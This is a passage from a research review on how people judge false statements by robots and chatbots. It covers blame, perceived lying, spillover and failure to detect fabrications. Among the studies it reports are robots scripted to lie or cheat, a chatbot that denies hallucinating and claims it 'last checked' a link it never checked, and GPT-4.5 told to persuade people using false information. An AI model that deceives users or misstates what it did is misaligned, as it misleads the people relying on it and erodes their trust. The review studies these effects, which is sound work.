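The best known of these studies, *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), examined whether people would hold a robot responsible for harming them. Forty undergraduates at the University of Washington each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. Robovie seemed to act by itself, but a researcher in another room controlled it.

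The robot Robovie chatted with each student about bonsai trees and complimented the student's shoes. It then ran a scavenger hunt in which the student could win $20 by spotting at least seven listed items in two minutes. Every student found at least seven, but Robovie told each of them that they had found only five.

The *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the researchers' script for what came next. If a student objected, Robovie replied, "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that." It suggested that the student had seemed nervous and insisted that the decision about the prize was its own responsibility. The researchers also prepared replies for students who called the result unfair or said Robovie was malfunctioning.

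In the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), co-author Heather Gary says that most of the students argued with Robovie about its wrong count, and some accused it of lying or cheating. Nobody had told them why the count was wrong, so some people do use the word "lie" even when no narrator tells them what the machine believes. Gary gives no number, but "some" suggests a much smaller share than Kneer's 92%.

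The researchers separated such accusations from plain disagreement. They classed "You're wrong! I found eleven items" as an objection without an accusation, and "You cheated!" as accusatory. A student who only corrects the count may still suspect a lie, and one who shouts that the robot cheated may only be venting frustration. What people say directly to a machine is in some ways better evidence than their rating of a story, but it is harder to interpret.

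In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree, less than they would a human but more than a vending machine. They could hold it accountable without thinking it had lied, just as a careless human scorekeeper would be accountable for an honest miscount. With only 40 students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly four-fifths.

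Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that most of the students believed Robovie could think and half considered it conscious, but only about 30% believed it had emotions. They split evenly between seeing it as technology and seeing it as something between a technology and a human.

The script probably encouraged accusations. An honest scorekeeper who had miscounted would look at the student's list, but Robovie acknowledged the crossed-out items and still refused to change its count. The students may have been reacting to this refusal as much as to the false number. A chatbot that apologises as soon as a user corrects it gives a different impression.

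### Robots that cheat at games

Cheating usually shows intent more visibly than a false statement does. In 2010 Short and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a robot that, depending on the condition, played fairly, cheated by announcing the wrong winner, or cheated by changing its hand gesture after seeing theirs. Players rated the games with cheating as less fair and less honest, and tended to credit the cheating robot with more of a mind. They were more inclined to see the changed gesture as deliberate and the false announcement as a malfunction.

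A player who sees the robot switch from paper to rock just after she shows scissors can see that it used information about her move. If the robot only announces the wrong result, it could have misread her hand. This difference matters for chatbots because they can give false answers but have no physical move to switch.

Litoiu and colleagues proposed in 2015 that people have an evolved "cheating detector", which makes them quick to see agency in anything that takes unfair advantage of them. Another possibility is that people generally pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good. Either way, these players inferred a mind from what looked like cheating, whereas the participants who read Kneer's vignette first learned what the robot believed and then judged that it had lied. A wrong cancellation date that happens to profit the hotel might similarly lead the guest to infer a mind behind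 it.

Results were more mixed when researchers compared a cheating robot with a cheating human. Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, showed people short videos of the board game Battleship, in which each player calls out shots at ships hidden behind a divider. Each participant watched either a human or a small humanoid robot play twice, once honestly and once dishonestly. In the dishonest game, the player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. The researchers analysed ratings from 179 people on seven-point scales.

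| Average rating | Honest human | Cheating human | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |

Viewers rated both players as much less trustworthy when they cheated, so they did not simply excuse the robot as a faulty device. Cheating raised the human's intentionality rating about twice as much as the robot's, which suggests that viewers were less sure the robot meant to cheat, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Viewers also rated the robot as more intelligent when it cheated and the human as less intelligent. Ullman and colleagues suggest that cheating seemed a surprisingly clever thing for a robot to do.

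The intentionality ratings need some caution. Participants rated the player on the single word "intentionality", and even the honest robot scored 4.91, so they may have been rating how purposeful its moves looked rather than any intent to deceive. The videos also showed the robot moving the ship after its opponent had called the shot, and a chatbot user never sees anything comparable.

### What users write when a chatbot is wrong

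Chat logs come closer to the guest's situation, because the users have an ordinary task and see only the chatbot's words. In the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) searched a public collection of nearly a million conversations with ChatGPT models from April 2023 to April 2024. Erdal narrowed these to longer English conversations without programming code, then looked for users who noticed a false answer and kept challenging it. Erdal found 24 such conversations and analysed six in detail.

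Most of these six users treated the falsehood as a failure of knowledge or performance. One asked about a Canadian court case and received an invented story about a girl whose parents refused her a blood transfusion. The user corrected the chatbot, got another false version, and eventually pasted in a long, accurate passage for it to work from. Another asked for a passage from an ancient Greek author that the chatbot claimed to be quoting, saw that the quotation was still wrong, and left without complaining. The user in the thesis's title had received three dead links to a laptop support page.

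A chatbot gave one user the wrong catalogue number for an asteroid. The user corrected it and asked, "did you hallucinate?", which is close to asking whether the answer was confident fabrication. The chatbot denied it and called the number an error in the information provided. The user politely disagreed, pointing out that AI systems were widely known to hallucinate. People who know the term can explain a false answer as neither a lie nor an ordinary mistake, but Kneer's yes-or-no question did not offer that option.

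Only one of the six users suggested deliberate deception. After several links failed, this user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" The chatbot said yes and apologised for misleading the user, who then rebuked it. But this user had earlier instructed the chatbot to make up answers when it didn't know them, so the case is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would suspect.

A chatbot's reply can influence whether people think it lied. Erdal argues that a language model has no memory of why it produced an earlier answer, so a confession is no better evidence of its motives than a denial. The model produces a reply that fits the question. A user who asks whether it lied may get an admission, and one who asks whether the link was out of date may get an explanation about changes to the website. Each user could take the reply as confirmation of what they already suspected, even though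 their suspicion had prompted it. In the laptop conversation, the chatbot suggested that the link might have changed since it "last checked", although it had never checked the link.

These conversations can't show how often people think a chatbot has lied. Erdal picked the six for their analytical interest and found most of them by searching for repeated apologies from the chatbot, which would miss users who gave up after one false answer. Nobody interviewed the users, who were talking to older models, mostly without web access, at a time when chatbots were new to many people. The logs do show that users who catch a false answer can respond in several ways, including by accusing the chatbot of lying.

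### Companion, tool or machine

People's existing beliefs about a chatbot may affect how they explain a false statement it makes. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether a short video could change those beliefs. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to one of four groups. One group watched a video explaining how language models predict the next word. Another watched a video presenting the models as tools for everyday tasks, and a third watched one presenting them as companions able to connect with people. The fourth group watched no video. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

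The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It raised ratings of cognitive capacities from 4.47 to 5.00 and of emotional ones from 1.62 to 2.15, but ratings of bodily capacities such as tiredness stayed near the bottom of the scale. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. The machine and tool videos did not noticeably change how much of a mind people saw. Explaining next-word prediction therefore did not lead people to think of a language model as mindless, perhaps because their ratings of its emotions were already low.

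People who watched the companion video saw more of a mind in models than those who watched the tool video, but they rated their trust in a model's output at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for the tool group.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people in August 2025, using 10 of the capacities, and the companion video had the same effect. Ratings of cognitive capacities were slightly lower than in the first experiment, at 5.22 compared with 5.58. This time, some participants answered factual questions before giving their ratings, with help from a fictitious model called Theta, some of whose replies were wrong or self-contradictory. In the companion group, participants who had used Theta's replies gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not, at 5.41 compared with 5.83. The difference was similar in the tool group. Brief experience with an unreliable system may reduce how much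 thinking people attribute to it, although the participants also saw correct and consistent replies.

The videos had little effect on whether people adopted Theta's answers, except that people who had watched the machine video relied less on self-contradictory replies. Knowing that a model predicts words may prompt people to check its answers even if it doesn't change their view of the model's mind.

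The companion video may affect judgments of lying, because someone who credits a chatbot with more memory and intention can more easily call its false answer a lie. A company that markets a chatbot as a friend could therefore face more accusations of dishonesty when the chatbot gets things wrong. But seeing a chatbot as having more of a mind doesn't help a user work out what it knew about a particular cancellation date. To test the link, researchers would have to show people the videos, let them discover a false answer without being told its cause, and ask them to explain it in their own words before anyone mentions lying.

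## Whom people blame, and for what

Even after the guest decides whether the chatbot lied or just got the date wrong, she may not know whom to blame. The hotel put the chatbot on its website and keeps her money, but a software company built the chatbot. A friend might point out that she could have read the terms herself.

### How a wrong answer becomes blame

In the path model of blame, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues developed, people arrive at blame through a series of questions. They first ask whether someone caused the harm, and then whether that person meant to. If so, they consider the person's reasons, since a good enough reason can excuse a deliberate act. If not, they ask whether the person had an obligation to prevent the harm and was able to.

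The grounds for blame differ among the four hotel answers. The sales lie was meant to make money, which is a poor excuse. Nobody intended the record to be outdated, but the hotel had a duty to correct it and could easily have done so. The software company could have prevented the invented deadline by making the chatbot stop when it found no record, and the hotel could have tested the chatbot before guests relied on it. The admitted guess makes the guest partly responsible for checking, because the warning gave her a reason to telephone the front desk.

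*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this model on 199 Americans who acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice or an AI system that deletes a business's files. The jurors said whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. They also assigned each party a percentage of the fault.

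The model predicted the order of blame well. Among people and companies that had caused harm unintentionally, those with more of the duty and ability to prevent it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. The model predicted the amounts much less well. Two parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% after shuffling. So even if we knew that the hotel and the software company could both have prevented the false date, we could not tell from that how a guest would split the blame between them.

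### When people approve of a deceptive robot

The part of the model about reasons matters most for deliberate deception, which some people accept from a robot if the purpose is kind. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave 498 people one of three stories:

- Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks a robot carer when her husband will be home. The robot knows that he died about three years ago and tells her he will be home soon.
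- A robot housekeeper in a holiday rental secretly films a guest while it cleans.
- A robot working in a shop helps a colleague, Anita, to carry a couch and says it will feel sore tomorrow, although it can't feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and finds someone else to help.

| | Comforting falsehood | Hidden camera | Feigned soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot's behaviour was deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
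| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Average approval (−100 to 100) | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Saw nobody else as deceptive | 79% | 20% | 75% |

Participants found the comforting falsehood and the feigned soreness about equally deceptive, but their approval differed by 62 points. When asked how they would justify the robot's behaviour, most of those who read about Maria mentioned sparing her feelings or preventing harm. Only ten participants called the falsehood unjustifiable, compared with 38 for the soreness and 58 for the camera. Individual approval ratings in Maria's case still varied widely.

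The hidden camera was the only case in which most people saw someone besides the robot as deceptive too. Rosero and colleagues conclude that participants traced this deception more to the robot's designers than to the robot, but in their data 111 participants named the owner or manager of the property and only 16 named the programmer or creator. The owner has the most obvious reason to want recordings of a guest. Similarly, a guest who suspects a sales lie would probably blame the hotel first, because it gains from the booking.

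The question about other people covered only whether they had behaved deceptively, so it would not capture a participant's view that a programmer had been careless. Each type of deception also had just one story. The stories about the camera and the comforting falsehood differ in what the robot conceals, who benefits and how much the victim has to lose, and any of these differences could explain the ratings.

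### Intentions for people, outcomes for machines

César Hidalgo writes in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." He bases this on dozens of experiments he ran, in which thousands of Americans judged the same events, described as the work of either a human or a machine. The events included an excavator accidentally digging up a grave and a tsunami alert failing to warn a coastal town.

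The summary comes from a statistical model that predicts how morally wrong people will find an event from how harmful and how intentional they think it was. In simplified form, with *H* for harm, *I* for perceived intention and the other letters for constants, the model is roughly

wrongness of a human's act = *a* + *bHI*

wrongness of a machine's act = *c* + *dH*

People judge a harmful act by a human more harshly when it seems intentional, and the more harm it does, the more intention matters. So an accident seems much less wrong than deliberate harm. Intention makes almost no difference to how people judge a machine, which explains why participants were less forgiving of machines than of humans after accidents, especially when someone was physically hurt.

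If a hotel clerk who lies and one who bullshits cost the guest the same amount of money, the difference in wrongness is *bH* times the difference between their perceived intentions. This fits the earlier evidence that people often judge human bullshitters more mildly than liars. For two chatbots, the difference is close to zero, so a chatbot that invents a date should seem about as bad as one that lies. A chatbot that relies on an outdated record should seem about as bad too, since the error costs the guest just as much.

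That prediction goes beyond Hidalgo's examples, which are mostly physical events. If few of the machine scenarios looked intentional, the model had little data on how people react to a machine that clearly means to mislead them. Participants given the story about Maria did take the robot's purpose into account.

Kneer and Stuart's experiment in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* is harder to reconcile with the model. They gave 347 people a version of the Jarvis story in which the farming robot is aware of a 20% chance that its fertiliser will pollute the groundwater. The simplest Jarvis has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but no concept of pollution or human health. A more sophisticated version has those concepts and can form hypotheses about what people think. The most sophisticated version also has something like emotions. Many people fall ill in half of the stories, and nobody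 does in the other half.

Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were much less willing to say it knew it was putting people at risk. Adding emotions made no clear difference, and neither did whether anyone was hurt. This is close to the opposite of what Hidalgo's summary would suggest, because people cared about what the machine understood and hardly at all about the outcome.

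The studies may conflict partly because they asked different questions. Hidalgo modelled how wrong an act seemed, and Kneer and Stuart found that participants rated the act about equally wrong whichever robot did it. Only the ratings of knowledge and blame differed. People can think that a machine did something wrong without thinking that it deserves blame, just as they can with a small child. It is still unclear why the outcome had so little effect, but perhaps it was because everyone read about the same danger, whether or not it led to illness. For chatbots, the safer prediction is that people will see lies and fabrications as about equally wrong, though they may assign different amounts of blame for them.

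In a direct test, researchers would tell participants that a clerk or a chatbot gave a hotel guest a false cancellation date, and vary whether the speaker lied, made the date up or relied on an outdated record. The date and the guest's loss would stay the same. Participants would then rate how wrong the act was, how intentional it seemed, and how much blame the speaker, the hotel and the software company each deserved. The important result would be whether ratings of the lie and the invention differ less for the chatbot than for the clerk.

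The test would have to be large. If the gap is 0.4 standard deviations for clerks and zero for chatbots, researchers would need about 800 people, nearly 200 in each of four groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the gap for chatbots is half that for clerks, they would need more than 3,000 in total. A small study that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence that none exists.

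### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to directly compare blame for a machine's lies, confident fabrications and honest errors. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) covers a chatbot's fabrications, factual errors and bias, but it is about which apologies people prefer afterwards.

*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) provides the closest evidence on how people distinguish fabrication from deception. Banks interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them a mock conversation in which a chatbot helps someone plan a holiday in Hawaii. The chatbot recommends a hotel inside a volcano and describes a rare species of flying dog. Fifteen participants called this bad behaviour. Four called it good, but they hadn't noticed that the claims were false. The other nine had mixed or unclear views, partly because they found it funny or thought the user could tell it was made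 up.

Banks wrote the scenario to represent dishonesty, but participants mostly described it as a machine getting things wrong. They mentioned hallucination or unintentional untruth 19 times, and lying, misleading or failing to admit a known falsehood only seven times, though one person could account for several mentions. There were also 14 mentions of consequences such as danger, wasted money and lost trust. This gives some support to the idea that people consider the consequences of a machine's falsehood, although the study did not compare these responses with judgments of a human travel agent who said the same things.

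A claim about flying dogs is also obviously false and easy to laugh at. A wrong cancellation date can sound plausible, so the guest finds out only after it has caused her a loss. People might be quicker to suspect deception in that case, or they might still see it as a mistake but be angrier about it.

### Maker, machine or user

People who have received false answers from a chatbot more often blame its designers than the chatbot itself. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who said they had received deceptive responses. Asked who was responsible, 50% chose the designers or creators, 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose users. Those who encountered false answers very often tended to blame the designers, while those who rarely encountered them tended to blame the company.

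Twelve of the respondents also gave interviews in early 2024. Nine of them stressed that ChatGPT does not deceive intentionally, because it isn't conscious. One said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." Eight held the developers responsible and five the company that runs the service, while four accepted that users bore some responsibility. Only one held ChatGPT alone responsible, because he had dealt with nobody else. These answers follow the path model fairly closely, since people who see no intention go on to ask who could have prevented the problem.

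Zhan and colleagues defined deception very broadly in their survey. Respondents most often reported oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated information (47%), and only 16% reported fabricated stories. The survey asked about responsibility only once, for all types together, so it can't show whether people assign blame differently for each type. For example, they may blame a developer for a made-up story but a lack of updates for an old fact.

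Many of the people Banks interviewed also held humans responsible for what a chatbot did. Some attributed its behaviour to its programmer. Others criticised the user for writing a vague prompt or for arguing with the chatbot instead of ending the conversation. Those who faulted the prompt were often the more experienced participants. Knowing more about chatbots may therefore make people harsher towards other users, because they can see how the user might have avoided the problem.

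How much people blame the machine depends a great deal on how researchers ask. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 36% of jurors gave the AI system some fault in at least one of their two stories. In the ChatGPT survey, 21% of people picked the chatbot over every other party. When people divide responsibility in percentages, the machine's average share can be below 10%.

Courts don't offer the machine as an option at all, because it is not a legal person and can't pay. To see where its share would go, Nguyen and colleagues told their jurors this and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had given the same first answer to a story about a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI system, 35% to the person who used it and 15% to the system itself. They then diverged:

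| Share of fault | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first juror passed the machine's whole share to the company. The second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third cut the company's share and gave more to the two people involved. Of the 97 answers that had put some fault on the machine, 73% moved more than a small amount of it to the victim or the user. Much of this increase was proportional, like the second juror's. In 27% of the answers for which the researchers could calculate it, the victim or user received more than a proportional increase would give them.

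The hotel's guest would be open to blame both as the user and as the victim. But the 27% may be too high, because some people change their answers when asked the same question twice. At this stage, the study had no group that divided the fault again without hearing anything new, which would have shown how often this happens.

### Whether a human-like machine shields the company

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center left almost all of its resident physicians out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations, although many were treating patients on the front line. Its leaders apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms". Some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks" and carried signs saying they didn't trust "them".

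In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that "hallucination", a word from human psychology, encourages people to see a chatbot as an agent. People may then blame the chatbot instead of its programmers or the people who used it. Once such systems spread to areas like health care, it could become unclear who is responsible for a harmful mistake. This is one reason the three prefer the word "bullshit".

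The argument depends on two claims about psychology. The first is that people who see more of a mind in a machine blame it more. The second is that this extra blame reduces the blame on the people behind it. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested both claims in three studies. In the first, 180 people read about real-life incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided 100% of the responsibility among four parties. On average, they assigned 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company and 17% to the government. For each point higher that participants rated the AI on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind it had, they assigned about four percentage points more responsibility to the AI and about three fewer to the company.

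These were only correlations, so the other two studies varied how human the AI seemed. In the second study, 163 people read about an AI that either distributed vaccines or censored news. Some versions gave it a name, an age, hobbies, a dog and a favourite film. This time participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI more without having to blame anyone else less. They rated the human-like AI's fault at 3.03 out of 7, compared with 2.36 for the plain one. The company's rating did not fall; it was 6.04 when the AI seemed human and 5.63 when it did not, a difference that could easily be chance.

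The third study returned to having people divide 100% of the blame, with 101 participants judging a case in which an AI showed violent videos to a small child. Describing the AI as Tony, a guitar player who could make intentional decisions, raised its share from 6% to 10% and lowered the company's from 29% to 23%. Both differences were barely significant on a one-sided test and would not have been significant on the usual two-sided test. Because the shares had to total 100%, any increase in the AI's share also had to reduce someone else's. Joo acknowledges that the results depended on how she measured blame and notes that the company always received more blame than the AI.

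Kneer and Stuart report a similar pattern for the farming company that used Jarvis. Participants were less inclined to say that the company knew about the risk, or acted wrongly, when it used one of the more sophisticated robots. They also blamed the company somewhat less, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Kneer and Stuart take this as a sign that blame can move from companies to advanced machines. But a company that uses a robot with no concept of human health is more careless than one that uses a better robot, so participants may have been judging the company's choice of robot without shifting any blame to Jarvis.

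Blame can also shift from a machine to the person who sent it. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story about a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either a man called Woods or an autonomous AI system. Participants in all three countries held the AI pilot less responsible than Woods, and held the general who sent it more responsible than the general who sent Woods. The combined responsibility of pilot and general stayed about the same. Participants still held the general who sent the AI less responsible than they held Woods for the same act.

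Together, these results only modestly support the warning by Hicks and his co-authors. Seeing a mind in a machine leads people to blame it more, though from a low starting level, and doesn't reliably lead them to blame the company less. Even the first effect was weak at most in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, where jurors who credited their everyday AI systems with more agency or feeling gave the AI in the stories only slightly more fault, if any. One juror did reason as Hicks and colleagues fear, blaming an AI system for deleting files and seeing no separate fault in the company, which hadn't taken part in the deletion. Another gave the system some fault for the same event but added that it could only do what the company's settings allowed.

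None of these experiments varied the word used for a chatbot's falsehoods. Researchers could test the argument directly by telling one group that a chatbot had "hallucinated" a date, another that it had "bullshitted" and a third that it had given a wrong date, then asking each group how much blame the company deserved. "Bullshit" could easily shield the company as much as "hallucination" does, because it too describes something that people do.

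Kneer and Christen point out that a company can also try to shift blame deliberately. The hotel might tell the guest that the chatbot "decided" to offer Friday. The experiments suggest that this would slightly increase the blame on the chatbot, but they don't show that it would reduce the blame on the hotel. It might even draw attention to the hotel's choice to use the chatbot.

### Why comparisons of humans and machines disagree

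Some studies find that people judge machines more harshly than humans for the same act, and others find the reverse. The largest reversal within one project is in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025). In both of its experiments, an office assistant deliberately installs malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work, and this gets colleagues into trouble. In the first experiment, participants judged an unnamed "chatbot assistant" more harshly than a human personal assistant. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal and described only as an AI or a human, and participants judged the AI less harshly than the human.

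| Study | What happened | Machine compared with human |
|---|---|---|
| Kneer | A receptionist misleads a guest | Blamed about as much |
| Stuart and Kneer | A farm manager's fertiliser makes people ill | Blamed less |
| Kneer and Christen | A pilot bombs surrendering soldiers | Act equally wrong, pilot held less responsible |
| Manoli and colleagues, first experiment | An unnamed office assistant sabotages work | Judged more harshly |
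| Manoli and colleagues, second experiment | An assistant called Ezal sabotages work | Judged less harshly |
| Scientific American (Hidalgo) | Various accidents | Judged more harshly |

One likely reason for the disagreement is that some stories offer a human to blame instead of the machine and others don't. When the pilot is a machine, the general is an obvious person to blame. Stuart and Kneer similarly explain their result by saying that people faced with a bad outcome look for a human they can more easily hold responsible. In Kneer's hotel story, the robot receptionist tells the lie by itself and nobody else stands to gain from it, so participants have less reason to look for someone else to blame.

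Whether the act was deliberate also seems to matter. People tend to judge machines more harshly than humans for accidents, where a human can plead good intentions. In an experiment Manoli and colleagues describe, 248 people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same crash, and more so when the victim died. But according to other research that Nguyen and colleagues cite, people blame an automated driver less than a human when the two share control of a car and both make a mistake, perhaps because there is again a human to blame.

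The way a machine is described probably has its own effect on how people judge it. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a study in which participants rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. They credited the AI systems with more ability to act morally or immorally than their modest ratings of the systems' minds would suggest. Ratings also differed enough between systems that treating AI as a single category would be misleading. People may see a specialised chatbot assistant and a general AI called Ezal as different things. The second Ezal experiment changed both the name and the description, so it can't show which change reversed the result.

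The studies also asked different questions. Kneer asked about blame, Hidalgo about wrongness, and Kneer and Christen about moral responsibility. Manoli and colleagues asked how likely the assistant was to do various good and bad things, such as breaking the law after an authority had told it not to. Their question is closer to a judgment of character than to blame for a particular act.

A hotel chatbot has an owner who stands to gain from its falsehood, which should draw blame away from the chatbot. But the falsehood may look like an accident, which should make people less forgiving of the chatbot than of a clerk. Existing results don't show which effect would be stronger.

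### When one machine's wrongdoing counts against the rest

People may also hold one machine's behaviour against other machines that weren't involved. Manoli and colleagues call this moral spillover and designed their experiments to measure it. In the first, 720 people read about an assistant that either sabotaged the office computers or installed ordinary software. They then rated both that assistant and chatbot or human assistants in general.

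After reading about sabotage by one assistant, participants thought other assistants of the same kind were more likely to act immorally, less likely to act well, and less deserving of moral concern. These effects did not differ significantly between chatbots and human personal assistants.

The second experiment, with 684 people, used much broader groups. Participants who had read about Ezal the AI rated AIs in general more negatively, but those who had read about Ezal the human did not think any worse of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are all alike. Some of the double standard could also reflect experience. Participants know many humans, so they learn almost nothing about people from reading about one more saboteur, but they have met far fewer AIs.

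A hotel with an accurate chatbot could therefore suffer because of another hotel's dishonest one. The assistant in these experiments committed deliberate sabotage, which is much more serious than stating a wrong date, but the effect may not require bad intentions. Manoli and colleagues describe earlier work by Longoni and colleagues, who ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people on mistakes in government welfare programmes. When an AI system made a wrong decision, people generalised the failure to other AI systems more than they generalised a human official's failure to other officials.

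## How confident fabrication affects belief before anyone notices it

A guest who has just booked a room after reading that she can cancel until Friday has no reason to blame anyone yet. She will find out that the deadline is Thursday only if she tries to cancel. Participants in vignette studies know from the story that a statement was false, so their judgments about lying and blame all concern falsehoods that have already been discovered.

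How often people notice a falsehood therefore limits how often they make any of those judgments. In the earlier illustration, 31% of guests who knew the date was wrong would call the answer a lie. If only a quarter of guests notice, about 8% of all guests would call it a lie. The other three quarters believe the false date, and their opinion of the chatbot stays the same whether it lied, made the date up or read an outdated record.

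### How many false answers people miss

People spotted about a quarter of the subtle fabrications in an experiment by Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. The researchers had a September 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, now long out of date, write one true, one subtly false and one blatantly false answer to each of 54 general questions. For a question about the colour of the Sun seen from space, the true answer was white. The subtle fabrication was "a pale violet hue", and the blatant one described a secret guarded by space agencies and a shade of neon green.

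Each of 419 Americans read six true answers, six subtle fabrications and six blatant ones, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. Those who saw no warning detected 25% of the subtle fabrications and 48% of the blatant ones. On average, they rated true answers 3.98, subtle fabrications 3.29 and blatant ones 2.56. The average for subtle fabrications was therefore above the scale's midpoint of 3.

People may miss even more fabrications outside the laboratory. Nahar and colleagues left out obscure topics, but chatbots often fabricate on subjects that readers know little about. Their participants also had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which few people do when they use a chatbot.

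Another team came across fabrications by accident. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 people they were testing a new security chatbot. The participants used it to set up a work laptop, with separate tasks for the password, firewall, antivirus software, encryption and screen lock. After the third task, the researchers secretly swapped the chatbot for one they had trained to give bad advice. Both versions were based on Llama 3.2, a 2024 open model small enough to run on a desktop computer.

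The sound version was supposed to give only good advice, but it told some participants that they could run two antivirus programs as long as they used one only for manual scans. The researchers consider this inadvisable. None of those participants questioned the advice, and the researchers discovered it only when they went through the chat logs and the participants' actions afterwards.

### When nobody marks the answers

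A user who misses one false answer might still become suspicious after several. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a chat window and answered those five again.

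The advisor in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers gave it an answer to defend in each conversation and told it to be as persuasive as possible, using false information if necessary. Over the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against every participant's original answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students did not. In both, the fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about. In the third, 420 students were randomly assigned to see the correct answers or not. Their fifth question was one they had answered correctly and with great confidence, so the advisor was always wrong about it.

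| Share who adopted the advisor's fifth answer | Advisor always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, correct answers shown | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure, correct answers not shown | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student sure and right, correct answers shown | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Student sure and right, correct answers not shown | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

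Students who saw the correct answers relied less on an advisor with a bad record. When students didn't see the correct answers, four consecutive false answers had no detectable effect. The always-wrong advisor did slightly better than the always-right one in the last row, but that gap could easily be chance.

The 61% should be compared with the roughly 40% of such unsure students who, Jones and colleagues estimate, would have switched to the other option by chance. But the questions had only two options, so an advisor who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the student can pick the other answer. The students still leaned towards the advisor's answer after four errors in a row, when a careful reasoner would have leaned away from it.

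Most of the advisor's influence seems to have come from its explanations. In the third experiment, 17% of students who saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer adopted it on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. A chatbot that invents a cancellation date can also invent a reason for it, and the guest may find the reason more persuasive than the date.

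In this report's terms, the advisor was lying, because GPT-4.5 could usually have answered correctly and was instructed to mislead. But a student who can't detect a falsehood sees the same thing whether the chatbot is lying or fabricating, so the results are also some evidence about fabrication. They may overstate its effect, because a chatbot that fabricates isn't usually trying to win an argument. The students also earned nothing for correct answers, and the researchers measured their beliefs immediately after each conversation. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5.

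The fourth experiment used GPT-5, from August 2025, which is the newest model that participants in any of these studies talked to but no longer a leading one. Jones and colleagues compared it with human advisors who received the same instructions. When the advisor disagreed with the participant in the first conversation, 83% of participants adopted GPT-5's answer and 50% adopted the human's. Most of those first answers were correct, so participants were often right to switch, but they adopted GPT-5's answers this often before it had any track record. A good record raised its influence only a little further, if at all.

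### What people already know

People catch some false answers without help, mainly when they already know something about the subject. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments to look at participants whose original answer was right. The model persuaded about 82% of those who had been 50% confident to give up that answer, and about 60% of those who had been 90% confident. When people had low confidence, the model persuaded them of falsehoods about as easily as of truths.

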